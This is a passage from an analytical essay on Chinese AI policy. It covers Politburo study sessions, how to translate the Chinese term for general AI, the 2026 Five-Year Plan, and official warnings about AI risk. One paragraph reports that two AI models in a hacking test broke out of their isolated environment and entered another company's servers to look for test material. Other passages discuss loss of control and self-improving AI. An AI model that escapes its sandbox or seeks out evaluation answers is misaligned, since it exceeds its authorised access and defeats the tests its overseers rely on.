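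### Was there a third session in 2026?

No further AI session seems to have taken place in 2026. A People's Daily Online list shows a session on "future industries" on 30 January and one on disaster relief on 28 April. The January session came closest to AI. Its lecturer, Yu Xiaohui, runs a research institute under the industry ministry, and the Five-Year Plan includes robots and other "embodied" AI among the future industries, alongside hydrogen, fusion and 6G. In July, during Shanghai's world AI conference, United Daily News still counted only two sessions on AI, though it noted that no other frontier technology had had more than one.

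The 30 July session covered military modernisation, but this is weak evidence of AI's standing because the Politburo often studies a military subject just before Army Day on 1 August. The record is thinner for the autumn. Bishop (2026), in *Kim Jong Un to make state visit to PRC*, noted on 30 November that the party had announced no Politburo meeting that month, and study sessions usually follow those meetings.

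Elsewhere, Xi called AI "epoch-making" in January 2026 and urged a whole-nation approach, but he also warned provinces against reckless spending, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity*. On 8 July he told a meeting of scientists that the AI situation "urges people on, and also presses them". The warning to the provinces is more useful for judging his intentions, because a leader trying to mobilize the whole country regardless of expense would not ordinarily tell officials to slow down. But a leader who wanted to concentrate scarce chips in a few laboratories would also want the provinces to stop buying them.

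### How the specialists divided

Analysts in the DigiChina forum drew quite different conclusions from the same short text. Paul Triolo, of the Asia Society, thought the passage on chips was a direct response to American controls, particularly the AI Diffusion Framework, a Biden administration rule that would have rationed advanced chips by country. He thought Chinese leaders probably saw falling behind in AI as an existential threat and suspected the United States of racing to AGI to use it against them. He concluded that for Xi and the Politburo it was "game on for AI supremacy".

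Toner was struck by how little the message had changed while the technology changed so much. The table above partly contradicts this, since self-reliance, the whole-nation system and chips were all missing in 2018. But her comparison was with the party's messaging on AI in general. By 2025 those phrases had been standard in science policy for several years, and the drafters were bringing the AI text into line with existing policy language.

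Loke argues that Beijing sees AI as a contest it can win through adoption, "instead of a race toward the elusive artificial general intelligence". She ties this to Xi's "Four Orientations" from 2020, which she reads as saying that economic value should guide research. But the economy is only one of the four, alongside the frontier of world science, the country's major needs and people's health, so the formula supports frontier research about as well as practical application. Her stronger evidence is the headline, which ranks practical application second only to self-reliance, and the government's decision not to pick a few AGI champions after ChatGPT appeared.

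Other contributors took positions in between. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute noted that Xi had adopted the phrase "paradigm shift" for AI's effect on science, and judged that Beijing would tacitly support whatever ends up being called AGI if it was useful and had basic safeguards. Kevin Neville thought the discussion treated China as too much of an exception, because governments everywhere were trying to reduce their exposure to foreign technology. Bill Bishop, in his newsletter Sinocism, read the session as bad news for Nvidia, good news for Huawei, and more evidence that the separation of the US and Chinese AI systems had become irreversible. The separation has been slower than he suggested, since in November 2026 Washington was still closing loopholes that had allowed Chinese firms to use restricted chips remotely.

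### Advantage or defence?

Triolo and Loke agree that Beijing wants its own chips but disagree about why. The call for self-reliance can't settle the disagreement, because a government would make it in either case. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that China is racing to build AGI. If a racing government would use self-reliance language 95 percent of the time and a merely worried one 90 percent of the time, hearing it should raise her estimate to about 10.5 percent.

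India is a good check on whether the second figure is plausible. Its government adopted the slogan "self-reliant India" in 2020 and has since subsidised chip factories, yet few people in Washington conclude that India is racing to AGI. The European Union and the United States have also passed laws to bring chipmaking home. But India has faced nothing like the controls on China, so we should expect this language to be more common and more forceful from Beijing even if the aims were the same.

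If the language on self-reliance were purely defensive, it should follow American restrictions, and it largely does. Xi's remarks in Wuhan came just after the ZTE ban, and the 2020 formula followed the measures against Huawei. In April 2025 Washington restricted Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, only days before the study session. That timing is probably a coincidence, since officials usually spend about three months preparing a session. DeepSeek's success in January, or the Diffusion Framework issued the same month, would fit that schedule better.

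But defence can't be the whole explanation. Beijing was promoting indigenous innovation in 2006 and set its target for domestic chips in 2015, years before Washington restricted AI chips. The controls made an existing policy more urgent and easier to justify at home. A country whose chip supply was no longer under foreign control would also be freer to race, whatever it had originally intended.

The call to "take the lead and gain an advantage" is the best textual evidence for Triolo's view, but Xi has used similar words about technologies that nobody thinks he is racing to master. When the Politburo studied blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin, in October 2019, he asked for China to be at the forefront of theory, occupy the high ground in innovation and gain new industrial advantages. No crash programme followed, although the 2026 plan does include a national blockchain network. The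 call for an advantage in AI therefore seems to be what Xi normally asks of a promising technology.

Different wording could separate the two aims. The table sets out what an analyst might look for.

| What the text specifies | A government replacing imports | A government racing to AGI | Chinese texts so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target of extraordinary measures | Goods that foreigners can withhold | Training the most capable models | Chips, basic software and four other fields |
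| Measure of success | Share of chips made at home | Reaching a named capability before a rival, by a date | An "advantage", with no date or rival named |
| Who gets the chips | As many users as possible | A few chosen laboratories | A national computing network for many users |
| Who is in charge | Ministries, each in its field | One body that can overrule them for AGI | A party science commission covering all fields |

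The wording about who gets the chips should count for most, because reallocating them would impose a loss on somebody. An official can add "ahead of all other countries" to a document without taking anything from anyone, but an order for cloud companies to hand over half their best processors to two laboratories would harm their business, and they would complain. The national computing network in the plan is an ambiguous signal. Officials present it as a way to share computing power with more users, but a system that can monitor and schedule the country's chips would also make them easier to commandeer.

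If China's published plans included an order to move chips from shops and factories to an AGI laboratory, that would be strong evidence of a race to AGI. Import replacement could not explain the order, because moving chips would not increase the number China can make. The absence of such an order is only modest evidence against a race, because a racing government might keep it secret.

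## Does the Chinese term for general AI mean AGI?

The official Chinese term for general AI, 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), is not in the 2025 readout, but it appears in several other documents, including this year's Five-Year Plan. 人工智能 means "artificial intelligence", and 通用 means "general" or "in common use", so some translators write "artificial general intelligence" and others "general-purpose AI". An American official may take the first to mean a machine that can do any job and the second to mean a better office assistant.

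The Chinese term began as a counterpart to AGI. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET told Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat* that Ben Goertzel, a researcher who spent years in China, popularised "AGI" in the early 2000s. His colleague Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same idea. Hannas and Chang said their team had studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found that writers used the two terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. *From Foundation Intelligence to General Intelligence* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), for example, does this in its abstract.

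A translator at the same centre, CSET, disagreed and chose "general purpose AI" in a note to one Chinese text, because Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable system, not one that resembles human cognition. The note cites a study by Hannas and Chang for a fuller discussion.

Both could be right about different writers. Scientists who publish abroad, unlike Politburo drafters, have reason to match the English term. Chinese scholars also see the ambiguity. Yan Hongxiu distinguishes two senses of the character 通 in the term, "not confined to one field" and "like human intelligence".

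### The official record

| Text | Chinese wording | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| State Council AI plan, July 2017 | 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论 | Data-driven mathematical models and theories of general AI |
| Politburo readout, April 2023 | 要重视通用人工智能发展，营造创新生态，重视防范风险 | Value the development of general AI, foster an environment for innovation, take care to guard against risks |
| Beijing city measures, May 2023 | 探索通用人工智能新路径 | Explore new paths to general AI |
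| Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | 探索通用人工智能发展路径 | Explore paths for developing general AI |
| Government Work Report, March 2026 | No mention | |

Analysts disagree about which national document used the term first. The 2017 plan was consequential and contains the same Chinese term as the 15th Five-Year Plan, yet Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the newer plan the "first consequential national policy document" to mention AGI. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* quotes the term from the 2017 plan, then claims a few paragraphs later that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use it.

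The 2017 plan is the earliest national policy document that anyone in this dispute cites. According to Heide's GovAI post, *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, the April 2023 text was the first Politburo readout to promote general AI. The 2026 document seems to be the first Five-Year Plan to include the term. Trivium's claim is true only if the 2017 mention is too minor to count.

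### A research topic in 2017

The 2017 plan mentions general AI only briefly, in a box of research topics under eight headings. It is the last of five topics under "big-data intelligence", just before an "etc." The plan's goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030 do not include it. Elsewhere in the plan, 通用 describes chips, software and technical standards that many users can share, which slightly favours the translation "general-purpose".

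The drafters' boldest words about human ability are in a different passage, which calls for research to produce intelligence whose learning and thinking "approach or exceed the level of human intelligence" (接近或超过人类智能水平). That passage concerns "hybrid" intelligence, in which people and machines work together, and the matching list of topics includes brain-computer cooperation and keeping a human in the loop. An analyst who searched only for 通用人工智能 would miss the quoted words, and one who quoted them without this context might think that the State Council wanted machines to surpass human thinking on their own.

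CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* treats the 2017 plan as the announcement of China's intent to create AGI. A topic at the end of a list can't support that claim, because it tells researchers what they may study without setting a deadline or a required result. The study's better evidence is its review of Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022. Most covered routine applications, but a significant number dealt with possible forerunners of AGI. This shows what some scientists were working on, but not necessarily what the State Council wanted from them.

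The Jamestown article makes its case by linking general AI to another goal in the plan, AI with "strong generalization capabilities" (强泛化能力). That phrase appears in a separate passage on machine learning, where generalisation normally means handling examples that a program did not see in training, which even a spam filter must do.

### One sentence in April 2023

On 28 April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Politburo held its quarterly meeting on the economy. The readout contained the sentence in the table, and English-language readers soon saw it presented as a statement about AGI. The South China Morning Post's *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* explained AGI as "a more powerful version of current AI technologies". The newspaper supplied that explanation itself, and the Politburo did not define the term or specify which risks it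 meant.

Some accounts also get the occasion wrong. Kyle Chan's *Does China care about AGI?* (2026) correctly describes a Politburo meeting in one place but refers to a "study session on AI" in another. A study session would have meant a lecturer and about two hours on AI, whereas in April 2023 the subject got one sentence in a text about the economy.

The sentence was still a signal, because the leaders had never before singled out general AI in this way. But 重视, which means "value" or "attach importance to", is a mild verb, and the drafters applied it to the risks of general AI as well as its development. They gave no date and put no ministry in charge.

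### Half an explanation each

A couple of months later, *People's Daily* published "Focusing on General AI Development", which referred to the Politburo meeting and explained the term. It divided AI into specialised (专用) AI, which can complete only particular tasks with a particular set of algorithms, and general AI, which can take in and combine text, images and speech. When general AI is given a new task, it can "recall" related things it has done and use what it knows to find a creative solution.

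People who think Beijing means "general-purpose AI" rely on the contrast with specialised AI. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, published a staged debate in which a character called the Skeptic cites this contrast and adds that the article described general AI as in its "early stages". The Skeptic concludes that the article was about systems with several uses, not systems that outthink people. Chan prints the whole passage in Chinese and English, but his summary mentions only the contrast.

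The 2023 article that the Skeptic cites goes on to say that general AI is "also known as strong AI" (又称强人工智能) and can draw inferences "like a human" (能像人一样). Neither the Skeptic nor Chan's summary discusses these words. "Strong AI" is a technical term. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) puts "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese for "strong AI". One of the paper's seven authors was Gao Wen, who had lectured to the Politburo in 2018. In February 2025 Gao wrote in *People's Daily* that AI was in transition from weak to strong. ChinaTalk's other character, the Believer, uses Gao's article as evidence of a race but overlooks "strong AI" in the 2023 article.

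Quoting only "strong AI" and "like a human" to argue that Beijing wants AGI would therefore mislead readers about as much as quoting only the contrast with specialised AI. The contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because a writer who meant AGI would draw it just as one who meant general-purpose software would. English-language writers also introduce AGI by contrasting it with "narrow" AI, and *Is Artificial General Intelligence the Main Direction for the Development of AI?*, a Chinese article from August 2026, uses the letters AGI and sets it against specialised AI in the same sentence.

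The phrase "strong AI" favours the translation "AGI", but the example beside it describes nothing very remote, since by mid-2023 the best chatbots could already handle several kinds of data and tackle unfamiliar tasks. The phrase "early stages" also implies that the technology already exists in some form. The article makes most sense if the writer saw general AI as a range from the chatbots of the day, which "general-purpose AI" describes, to human-like ability, which "AGI" describes. The passage does not mention machines that surpass people or improve themselves, or a lasting advantage for whichever country reaches AGI first.

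*Economic Daily*, another state newspaper, also quoted the Politburo's sentence. According to Heide, the newspaper defined general AI as an AI system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". This definition doesn't compare general AI with people or with specialised software. An office assistant wouldn't need autonomy, but a system could have all four qualities and still fall well short of a person. Since two official papers explained the same phrase differently, the leadership had probably approved the wording without settling on a definition.

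English translations hid this vagueness. The Star's *AI to drive China's new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation* (2023), a South China Morning Post report on a *People's Daily* commentary of 26 June, says the commentary predicted that "artificial general intelligence" would drive a technological revolution. The fields it lists as likely to benefit include office work, drug development, remote sensing and weather forecasting, which is a modest list for a machine that can do nearly anything a person can.

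### Beijing's measures and the provinces

Beijing's city government published its "Several Measures" on general AI on 23 May 2023, less than four weeks after the Politburo meeting. It had probably begun drafting them earlier, because it was already interested in the subject and in 2020 had backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence under Zhu Songchun, a computer vision expert who had returned from Los Angeles. According to Jamestown, the institute aimed to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of people.

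The measures mostly addressed the needs of companies training large language models. The city planned to pool computing power from Alibaba's cloud business and a Beijing supercomputing centre, to gather training data, and to apply the results in government services, medicine, finance and driverless cars. Chan finds that the city used "AI" and "general AI" almost interchangeably, whereas Hannas and Chang say that "general AI" and "AGI" are interchangeable.

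Chan's reading fits poorly with the city's stated aim to "explore new paths" to general AI through robots and systems modelled on the brain. The city would not need new paths to products already on sale, so general AI here must mean a technology that did not yet exist. The document seems to use the term both for current large models and for something beyond them.

Other local governments followed. Anhui issued a three-year action plan for general AI, and a national competition there in late 2023 attracted more than 300 project teams. Inner Mongolia held its own competition with over 120 companies. In April 2025 Shanghai listed five branches of general AI, including embodied AI (AI that controls robots) and AI for science. ChinaTalk's Skeptic points out that the details in the local plans concerned health care, city management and similar services. Local officials tend to repeat the centre's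 latest phrase, so the number of such plans is weak evidence of what the phrase means.

Officials also applied the term to things that already existed. In April 2025 CCID (2025), a state research institute for the electronics industry, published slides on the "current state of development" of the general AI industry, which it measured by the market for large models. According to a brochure from Zhu's institute, the city's 2024 work report mentioned Tong Tong, an AI agent in the form of a little girl that the institute had created and billed as the world's first general intelligent agent. Tong Tong would have been the most important item in that report if officials had understood "general" to mean equal to people in nearly all intellectual work, so they probably meant something weaker.

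Analysts can also read AGI into other Chinese terms. Jamestown reports that in June 2025 the industry ministry told its units to coordinate "general large models and industry-specific large models" (通用大模型和行业专用大模型), and treats this as a sign that AGI had entered national industrial strategy. But the ministry was distinguishing models for any customer from models for particular industries, such as steelmaking, and did not use the term 通用人工智能. Jamestown also reads AGI into the State Council's August 2025 AI+ document, which does not refer to it directly.

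### What companies mean by AGI

Statements by the heads of Chinese AI companies are much easier to interpret. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview, "我们目的地是AGI" ("our destination is AGI"), using the English abbreviation in a Chinese sentence. Yang Zhilin, who runs the startup Moonshot, called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years.

Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, went furthest and was clearly describing more than an office assistant. In a September 2025 speech, he described AGI as a system with human-level general cognitive abilities and said the industry now regarded it as a certainty. He expected AI to go on to artificial superintelligence, which would surpass people and improve itself repeatedly.

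Even so, company heads differ on the threshold for AGI. Earlier in 2025 Wu had defined it more commercially, as able to perform more than 80 percent of human capabilities. Zhang Peng of Zhipu, another startup, said that his company existed to find out what AGI ultimately is. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* adds that companies often have no agreed definition, so a chief executive's remarks may reflect only a personal view. It also reports Zhu's complaint that most people use "AGI" as a fundraising term.

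The government's use of Chinese characters where the companies use an English abbreviation is very weak evidence that officials mean something more modest, because Chinese officials avoid foreign abbreviations in formal documents. The State Council wrote 人工智能 throughout the 2017 plan and never "AI", and the Chinese name of the AI+ initiative is 人工智能+. The Five-Year Plan is slightly more informative, since it came out about six months after Wu's speech and did not adopt his definition.

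### The 2026 clause, word by word

China's 15th Five-Year Plan mentions general AI in half a sentence. Contributors to DigiChina's forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) translated the term differently. Triolo wrote "artificial general intelligence", while Costigan wrote "general-purpose AI" and argued that the Chinese term refers to the uses of a system, not to human-like intelligence.

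The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* reproduces the Chinese sentence, which opens with 鼓励多模态、智能体、具身智能、群体智能等技术创新. This encourages innovation in multimodal AI (systems that handle images and sound as well as text), agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence, in which many machines cooperate. A reader can conclude that the leadership knows what frontier researchers are working on and approves of it. The verb 鼓励 ("encourage") leaves the work to companies and laboratories and assigns no task to officials.

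The sentence ends with 探索通用人工智能发展路径, "explore paths for developing general AI". General AI has its own verb here and is separate from the list of technologies. If the drafters had meant only software with many uses, they would have had little reason to add this clause, because China already sells plenty of multimodal models and agents. The term therefore probably means something beyond current products, which brings it somewhat closer in meaning to AGI, although the sentence doesn't show how far beyond them the drafters were thinking.

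发展路径 can mean "development path" or "development paths", since Chinese nouns do not normally mark the plural. Costigan's version has pathways "toward" general-purpose AI, and she infers from "pathways" that Beijing sees a goal some years away. She may be right, but the Chinese has no separate word for "toward" and could equally refer to ways of developing a field that already exists.

The most important word for judging Beijing's commitment is 探索 ("explore"), which Chinese officials generally use for matters on which they want trials before a decision. The same plan would "explore" building very large computing clusters and, as the last section noted, some of the special measures for chips. By contrast, it calls for "decisive breakthroughs" in its six key technologies. The verb is evidence that Beijing permits work on general AI and regards the route as unsettled, but not that it has ordered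 anyone to get there. If general AI means something as ambitious as AGI, the leadership has promised only to look into it, and if it means better chatbots, the plan has no AGI goal.

General AI also comes last in the sentence, with no date, budget or responsible ministry. According to the forum post, drafters who gave so few words to such an important invention probably did not understand it. They may equally have understood it but doubted that it was close, or kept the clause short because they remembered the trouble Made in China 2025 had caused them.

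The premier's Government Work Report, released the same month, omitted general AI and focused on the AI+ initiative and open-source models. Costigan argues that general AI was important enough for the five-year plan but not urgent enough for the one-year plan. The omission suggests that ministries had no public target for general AI in 2026, but the report would also have omitted a secret programme.

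The clause's wording is almost the same as that of Beijing's city measures from May 2023, so the national drafters seem to have adopted a phrase that had been in local use for nearly three years. Its inclusion in the Five-Year Plan still matters, because a provincial official who wants to build a general AI park can now cite the plan. A change of verb from "explore" to "accelerate" (加快) in later documents would be worth noticing, especially if the drafters also put a ministry in charge. Even a stronger verb would not be conclusive, since the 2017 plan called for breakthroughs (突破) in brain-inspired computing and no crash programme followed.

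## What does official talk of AI danger reveal?

The 2026 plan gives no forecast of how capable general AI will become. Official warnings might offer a clue, since officials who fear that AI will escape human control presumably expect it to become more capable than an office assistant. Chinese warnings have become more frequent and more vivid since 2025. In November 2026, the party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, raised the possibility that AI could threaten human survival.

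Chinese leaders might warn of AI danger because they have concluded that very powerful AI is coming, mean to develop it carefully, want foreigners to see China as the responsible power, or worry about what AI could do to party rule. The first two motives often go together, but a leader who expects very powerful AI has a reason to build it first as well as a reason to slow down. The heads of American AI companies have warned of catastrophe for years while building the systems they warn about. A Chinese warning is therefore poor evidence that China is not racing to build powerful AI. It could even slightly raise an analyst's estimate that China is racing, because a government that thought of AI as ordinary software would see little reason to fear it or to race for it.

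The details of a statement are more useful than its tone. An analyst can ask whom the speaker was addressing, which danger he named, and what he told officials to do about it.

### "Unprecedented" risks

At the April 2025 study session, Xi said that AI was bringing unprecedented opportunities and also "unprecedented risks and challenges". The word "unprecedented" is striking, but he used it for the opportunities too, and Xinhua's readout did not list the risks. He had already told officials in 2018 to study AI's potential risks and to keep the technology secure, reliable and controllable.

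The more informative addition in 2025 was an instruction to build systems for technical monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response. Governments build such systems for dangers that arrive suddenly and spread, such as floods and epidemics, so the instruction suggests that the leader was worried about more than biased algorithms. It doesn't settle which danger he had in mind, because he would want these systems as much for protests set off by a fake video as for a runaway machine.

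Xi repeated nearly the same words in July 2026, and officials now quote them. They have become a fixed formulation that a ministry can cite when it wants to write strict rules.

### A scientist in *People's Daily*

On 9 January 2026 *People's Daily* published a dialogue headlined "Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence" between Peng Fei, a commentator at the paper, and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who also runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. Superintelligence here means AI that far surpasses people. Peng began by contrasting it with general AI, which he said people discussed with enthusiasm. This supports the view that the party press presents general AI as desirable and whatever comes after it as the thing to fear.

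AI safety researchers anywhere would recognize the problem Zeng describes. Developers now teach models human values largely by having people judge their answers. In the *People's Daily* text, he said this method would probably fail with a superintelligence. He thought it safer for such a system to develop its own moral intuition and empathy than for people to impose rules on it. He wanted an international body with the power to enforce safety rules. He also said it would be better to slow down a little and make the foundations safe than to rush humanity into an irreversible disaster.

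The dialogue comes closer to calling for a slowdown than any other Chinese text discussed here. But Zeng is a scholar, and a dialogue ranks well below an editorial. The call was also aimed mostly abroad. Peng complained that some developed countries had their foot flat on the accelerator, and Zeng said that developed countries with advanced technology had a special duty not to build superintelligence without rules. In February, China Daily, the state's main English-language newspaper, published an English version, *Superintelligence development* (2026), with the subtitle "Better slow than sorry" and a note that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's. Such notes are routine, but an editor would not add one to a statement of party policy.

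The dialogue shows that *People's Daily* editors consider superintelligence a suitable subject for their readers and were willing to print a serious argument for caution, but not that anyone in the Politburo agreed with it.

### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi spoke at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. His second observation was that AI needs to be kept secure, controllable and always under human control, according to a Xinhua report that Beijing Review carried as *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). In the same passage he asked all sides to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which is how Chinese officials usually describe American chip controls.

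The wish for foreign goodwill explains much of this speech. Xi was addressing foreign delegates, and he combined the warning with offers to poorer countries. China will provide 5,000 training places over five years and bring a weather-warning system to 30 countries. Xi gives up nothing by agreeing that people should control AI, and it lets him present Washington as the obstacle to a sensible arrangement.

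Xi also warned against a "new historical injustice" in AI. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of ‘new historical injustice’ in AI* (2026) traced this to an old domestic story about what China suffered by falling behind in earlier technological revolutions. The fear of falling behind again encourages speed. Xi compared the policy to a legendary horse that can cover a thousand *li* in a day, which he wanted to run both fast and steadily. Two days later, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website explained that stability without speed is stagnation and speed without stability is recklessness. It listed risks including biased algorithms and the misuse of personal data, but did not mention machines escaping control.

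The website took up that subject within the week, because of an accident in the United States. During a test of hacking ability, two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke out of their isolated environment and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, to look for material about the test. A 24 July commentary on *Qiushi*'s website compared them to an exam candidate who breaks out of the hall to search the teacher's desk. Its writer took the danger seriously. He cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI escapes control entirely, as well as the doubts of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and concluded that more and more people regard the risk as real.

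He then blamed American policy, which he said left safety to the market, and insisted that refusing to develop or use AI was never the answer. In September, the state-run Global Times also reported the fears of three researchers at the American company Anthropic, in an article translated by Cowhig (2026), who runs a blog of Chinese texts. Such stories make American companies look reckless, so Chinese editors have a reason to run them whether or not they believe them.

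### What the security minister fears

Chen Yixin heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency. According to The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact* (2026), an article he published, reported in mid-September, is the ministry's most detailed account of AI risk so far. The first danger he named was to the stability of party rule. He warned that hostile forces could use AI to make fake video and audio. A fake clip of Xi or another senior leader could spread instantly and cause social turmoil. He also predicted that countries whose algorithms find targets and strike faster will have the advantage in war.

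Fear for party rule explains this article better than goodwill does, because a security minister does not win over foreigners by describing how someone might destabilise his government. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026) treats that fear as inseparable from China's pursuit of AI. Chen also wanted the party and the government to tighten their control of AI, and his own ministry would exercise some of that control. Like the CIA's cybernetics analysts in 1962, the ministry therefore has a reason to state the danger strongly.

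A ministry with these worries would press for rules on deepfakes and on what chatbots may tell the public. It would have much less reason to limit how capable models become, and Chen's point about warfare supports developing better algorithms as soon as possible.

Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a think tank linked to the security services, made a similar case in late November on the front page of *Study Times*, the Central Party School's newspaper. According to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026), he wrote that institutions lag behind technology, and he listed deepfakes, the manipulation of opinion and biased algorithms as new threats. He wanted faster legislation on AI and stronger central party leadership over national security. His main remedy was more AI, used in a national network that would pool data from many agencies and detect risks in real time.

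### An "intelligence explosion" in *Qiushi*

The most alarming text so far appeared in *Qiushi* on 16 November 2026. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post about AI safety in China, reports its warning that in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. In English, an intelligence explosion is a process in which AI improves itself, and each improved version is better at making the next. The usual Chinese translation, 智能爆炸, uses a word for a bomb exploding. *Qiushi* used 爆发, which can also describe an outbreak or a sudden surge, and some Chinese readers take the phrase to mean only a burst of progress. The ambiguity matters less here because the warning about human survival does not depend on how that term is translated.

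Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Earlier articles from the same publisher support his assessment. In June, *Qiushi*'s sister journal, *Red Flag Manuscript*, ran an essay by Yang Jianlei that described panic about machines replacing people as a confusion that could lead to strategic misjudgement. The essay also appeared on *Qiushi*'s website. In mid-July, *Qiushi* published a pen-name commentary, translated by Sinocism, titled "Let technology always remain a human tool". The very different idea of a tool that has its own goals and threatens its owners appeared in the journal four months later.

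However, jacquesthibs notes that some may read the article as the journal's own view, and that it does not call for slowing down. Xi's articles usually open an issue of *Qiushi*, and nobody could dismiss one of those as the journal's own view. An article by someone of lower rank may accurately describe its author's fears without binding any official. The lack of a call to slow down matters even more for judging intentions, because if leaders believed that self-improving AI might kill everyone and wanted to act on that belief, we would expect them to tell someone to stop doing something.

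The article may also have had a diplomatic motive, but its timing is weak evidence for one. Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the article appeared, and the next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. They had already agreed in September to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*. An alarming article in a party journal could have prepared officials for an agreement with a rival, or shown the Americans that Beijing was serious. But *Qiushi* comes out twice a month, so an issue was due around then anyway, and a speech in English would have been a more efficient way to impress Washington than an article for party officials.

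The same summit made word counts easier to misread. Trump announced in September that his administration would call AI "super intelligence" in its official communications, and China's foreign ministry said it respected the wording. American official texts now use the term for all AI, while in the January dialogue the Chinese equivalent meant something far beyond today's systems.

### Two weeks later

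If the leadership had approved the *Qiushi* article as a new line, other outlets should have started to repeat it, but they have not noticeably done so. Fu's front-page article came ten days later, and the dangers it describes, as reported by Hoje Macau, are familiar ones from the security services. On 30 November Global Times, a nationalist tabloid under *People's Daily*, mocked a New York Times opinion article that had predicted a Chinese panic over AI. *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI* attributes the panic to Americans and describes public debate in China as "notably more clear-eyed". Global Times would probably not have published this if its editors had been told to spread alarm about human survival, though the article was written in English for foreigners.

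The next day *People's Daily* ran an article on building a "safe and controllable" system for AI, which *Qiushi*'s website reprinted. Its author, Zhang Hongshi, is the party secretary of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, a provincial research body. He listed loss of control among the risks AI could create, but he relied on Xi's July speech for authority. He did not use the phrase "intelligence explosion" or mention the threat to human survival. Zhang apparently thought the July wording was still the approved one. He may also have written the article before 16 November, and two weeks is a short time for new wording to spread, given that Xi's phrase on development and security took six years.

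Gao Wen, the lecturer at the 2018 study session, appeared to take the opposite position at a forum in Hong Kong. He now directs Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state laboratory in Shenzhen, and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy. In early December the Russian news site SIA, relaying a South China Morning Post report, quoted him as saying that development comes first, that various worries should not lead to restrictions that hold AI back, and that regulators should concentrate on making systems reliable and trustworthy.

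However, Gao would restrict systems that might exceed the limits of their design or change their own goals. That is roughly the danger described in *Qiushi*, and Gao had co-written a paper on the security risks of strong AI five years earlier. Someone can consistently believe that self-directed AI would be extremely dangerous, that present systems are nowhere near it, and that the country should press on. If senior advisers commonly hold this view, the warnings reveal a real fear that puts almost no restraint on current work. That fear would begin to restrain work only when someone decided that a particular system met Gao's description, and he didn't explain how anyone would know.

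Company leaders don't appear to be holding back on self-improving AI. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu, a startup that says it is pursuing AGI, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. That would explain why their leaders discuss self-improving AI so calmly in the same month as the *Qiushi* article.

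### How alarm would become policy

The first sign would be a change in wording. If a Politburo readout or a *People's Daily* "commentator" article used the term "intelligence explosion", or Xi gave a speech about AI with goals of its own, it would show that the leadership had adopted the idea. Provincial papers would then repeat it within weeks. Officials could no longer dismiss the fear as an American fashion, but the change would still be only in rhetoric.

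Rules would be better evidence, depending on what they covered. Zhang proposed grading AI systems by risk, with close monitoring, audit records and human backup for the most dangerous ones. Zhang also proposed emergency drills and assigning responsibilities to specific posts. These are a provincial official's aspirations. They would become commitments if the State Council issued them with dates and named the ministries in charge.

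An analyst would still need to work out which fear had produced the rules. China's 2023 regulations on generative AI apply to services offered to the public and exempt models that companies develop but do not release to it. This makes sense if the main danger is what citizens might see. A model that never leaves the laboratory can't show the public a fake speech by Xi, but it could still copy itself, attack other computers or help train a more dangerous successor. A requirement to test and report on unreleased models would therefore be diagnostic evidence that Beijing fears losing control of the technology itself. So would testing whether models resist being shut down, rather than how they answer political questions.

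The strongest evidence of fear would be an order that hurt a Chinese company. Zhipu's plan for a self-training model could test this, because a government that believed the *Qiushi* article would at least want to inspect the project before it went ahead. If regulators made Zhipu postpone it while American laboratories continued, the government would be giving up something it values, and neither a wish for goodwill nor fear of deepfakes would explain the decision well. A delay that followed an agreement with Washington would be weaker evidence, since China would be getting something in return.

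Strict rules for companies would not rule out a state programme. A government that feared superintelligence but had decided to build it itself might first restrict private laboratories, then move their best people and chips into one it controlled. An analyst who saw new limits on self-improving models would have to check whether they applied to state laboratories such as Gao's.

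## Do stated AI priorities turn into money and computing power?

When Chinese officials declare support for an industry, its firms usually get some money, though often much less than the statements suggest. Economists have measured this across industries in general, but AI offers too few cases for statistics. Testing official statements about AI therefore means tracing who paid for what after each one.

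### What official support has been worth

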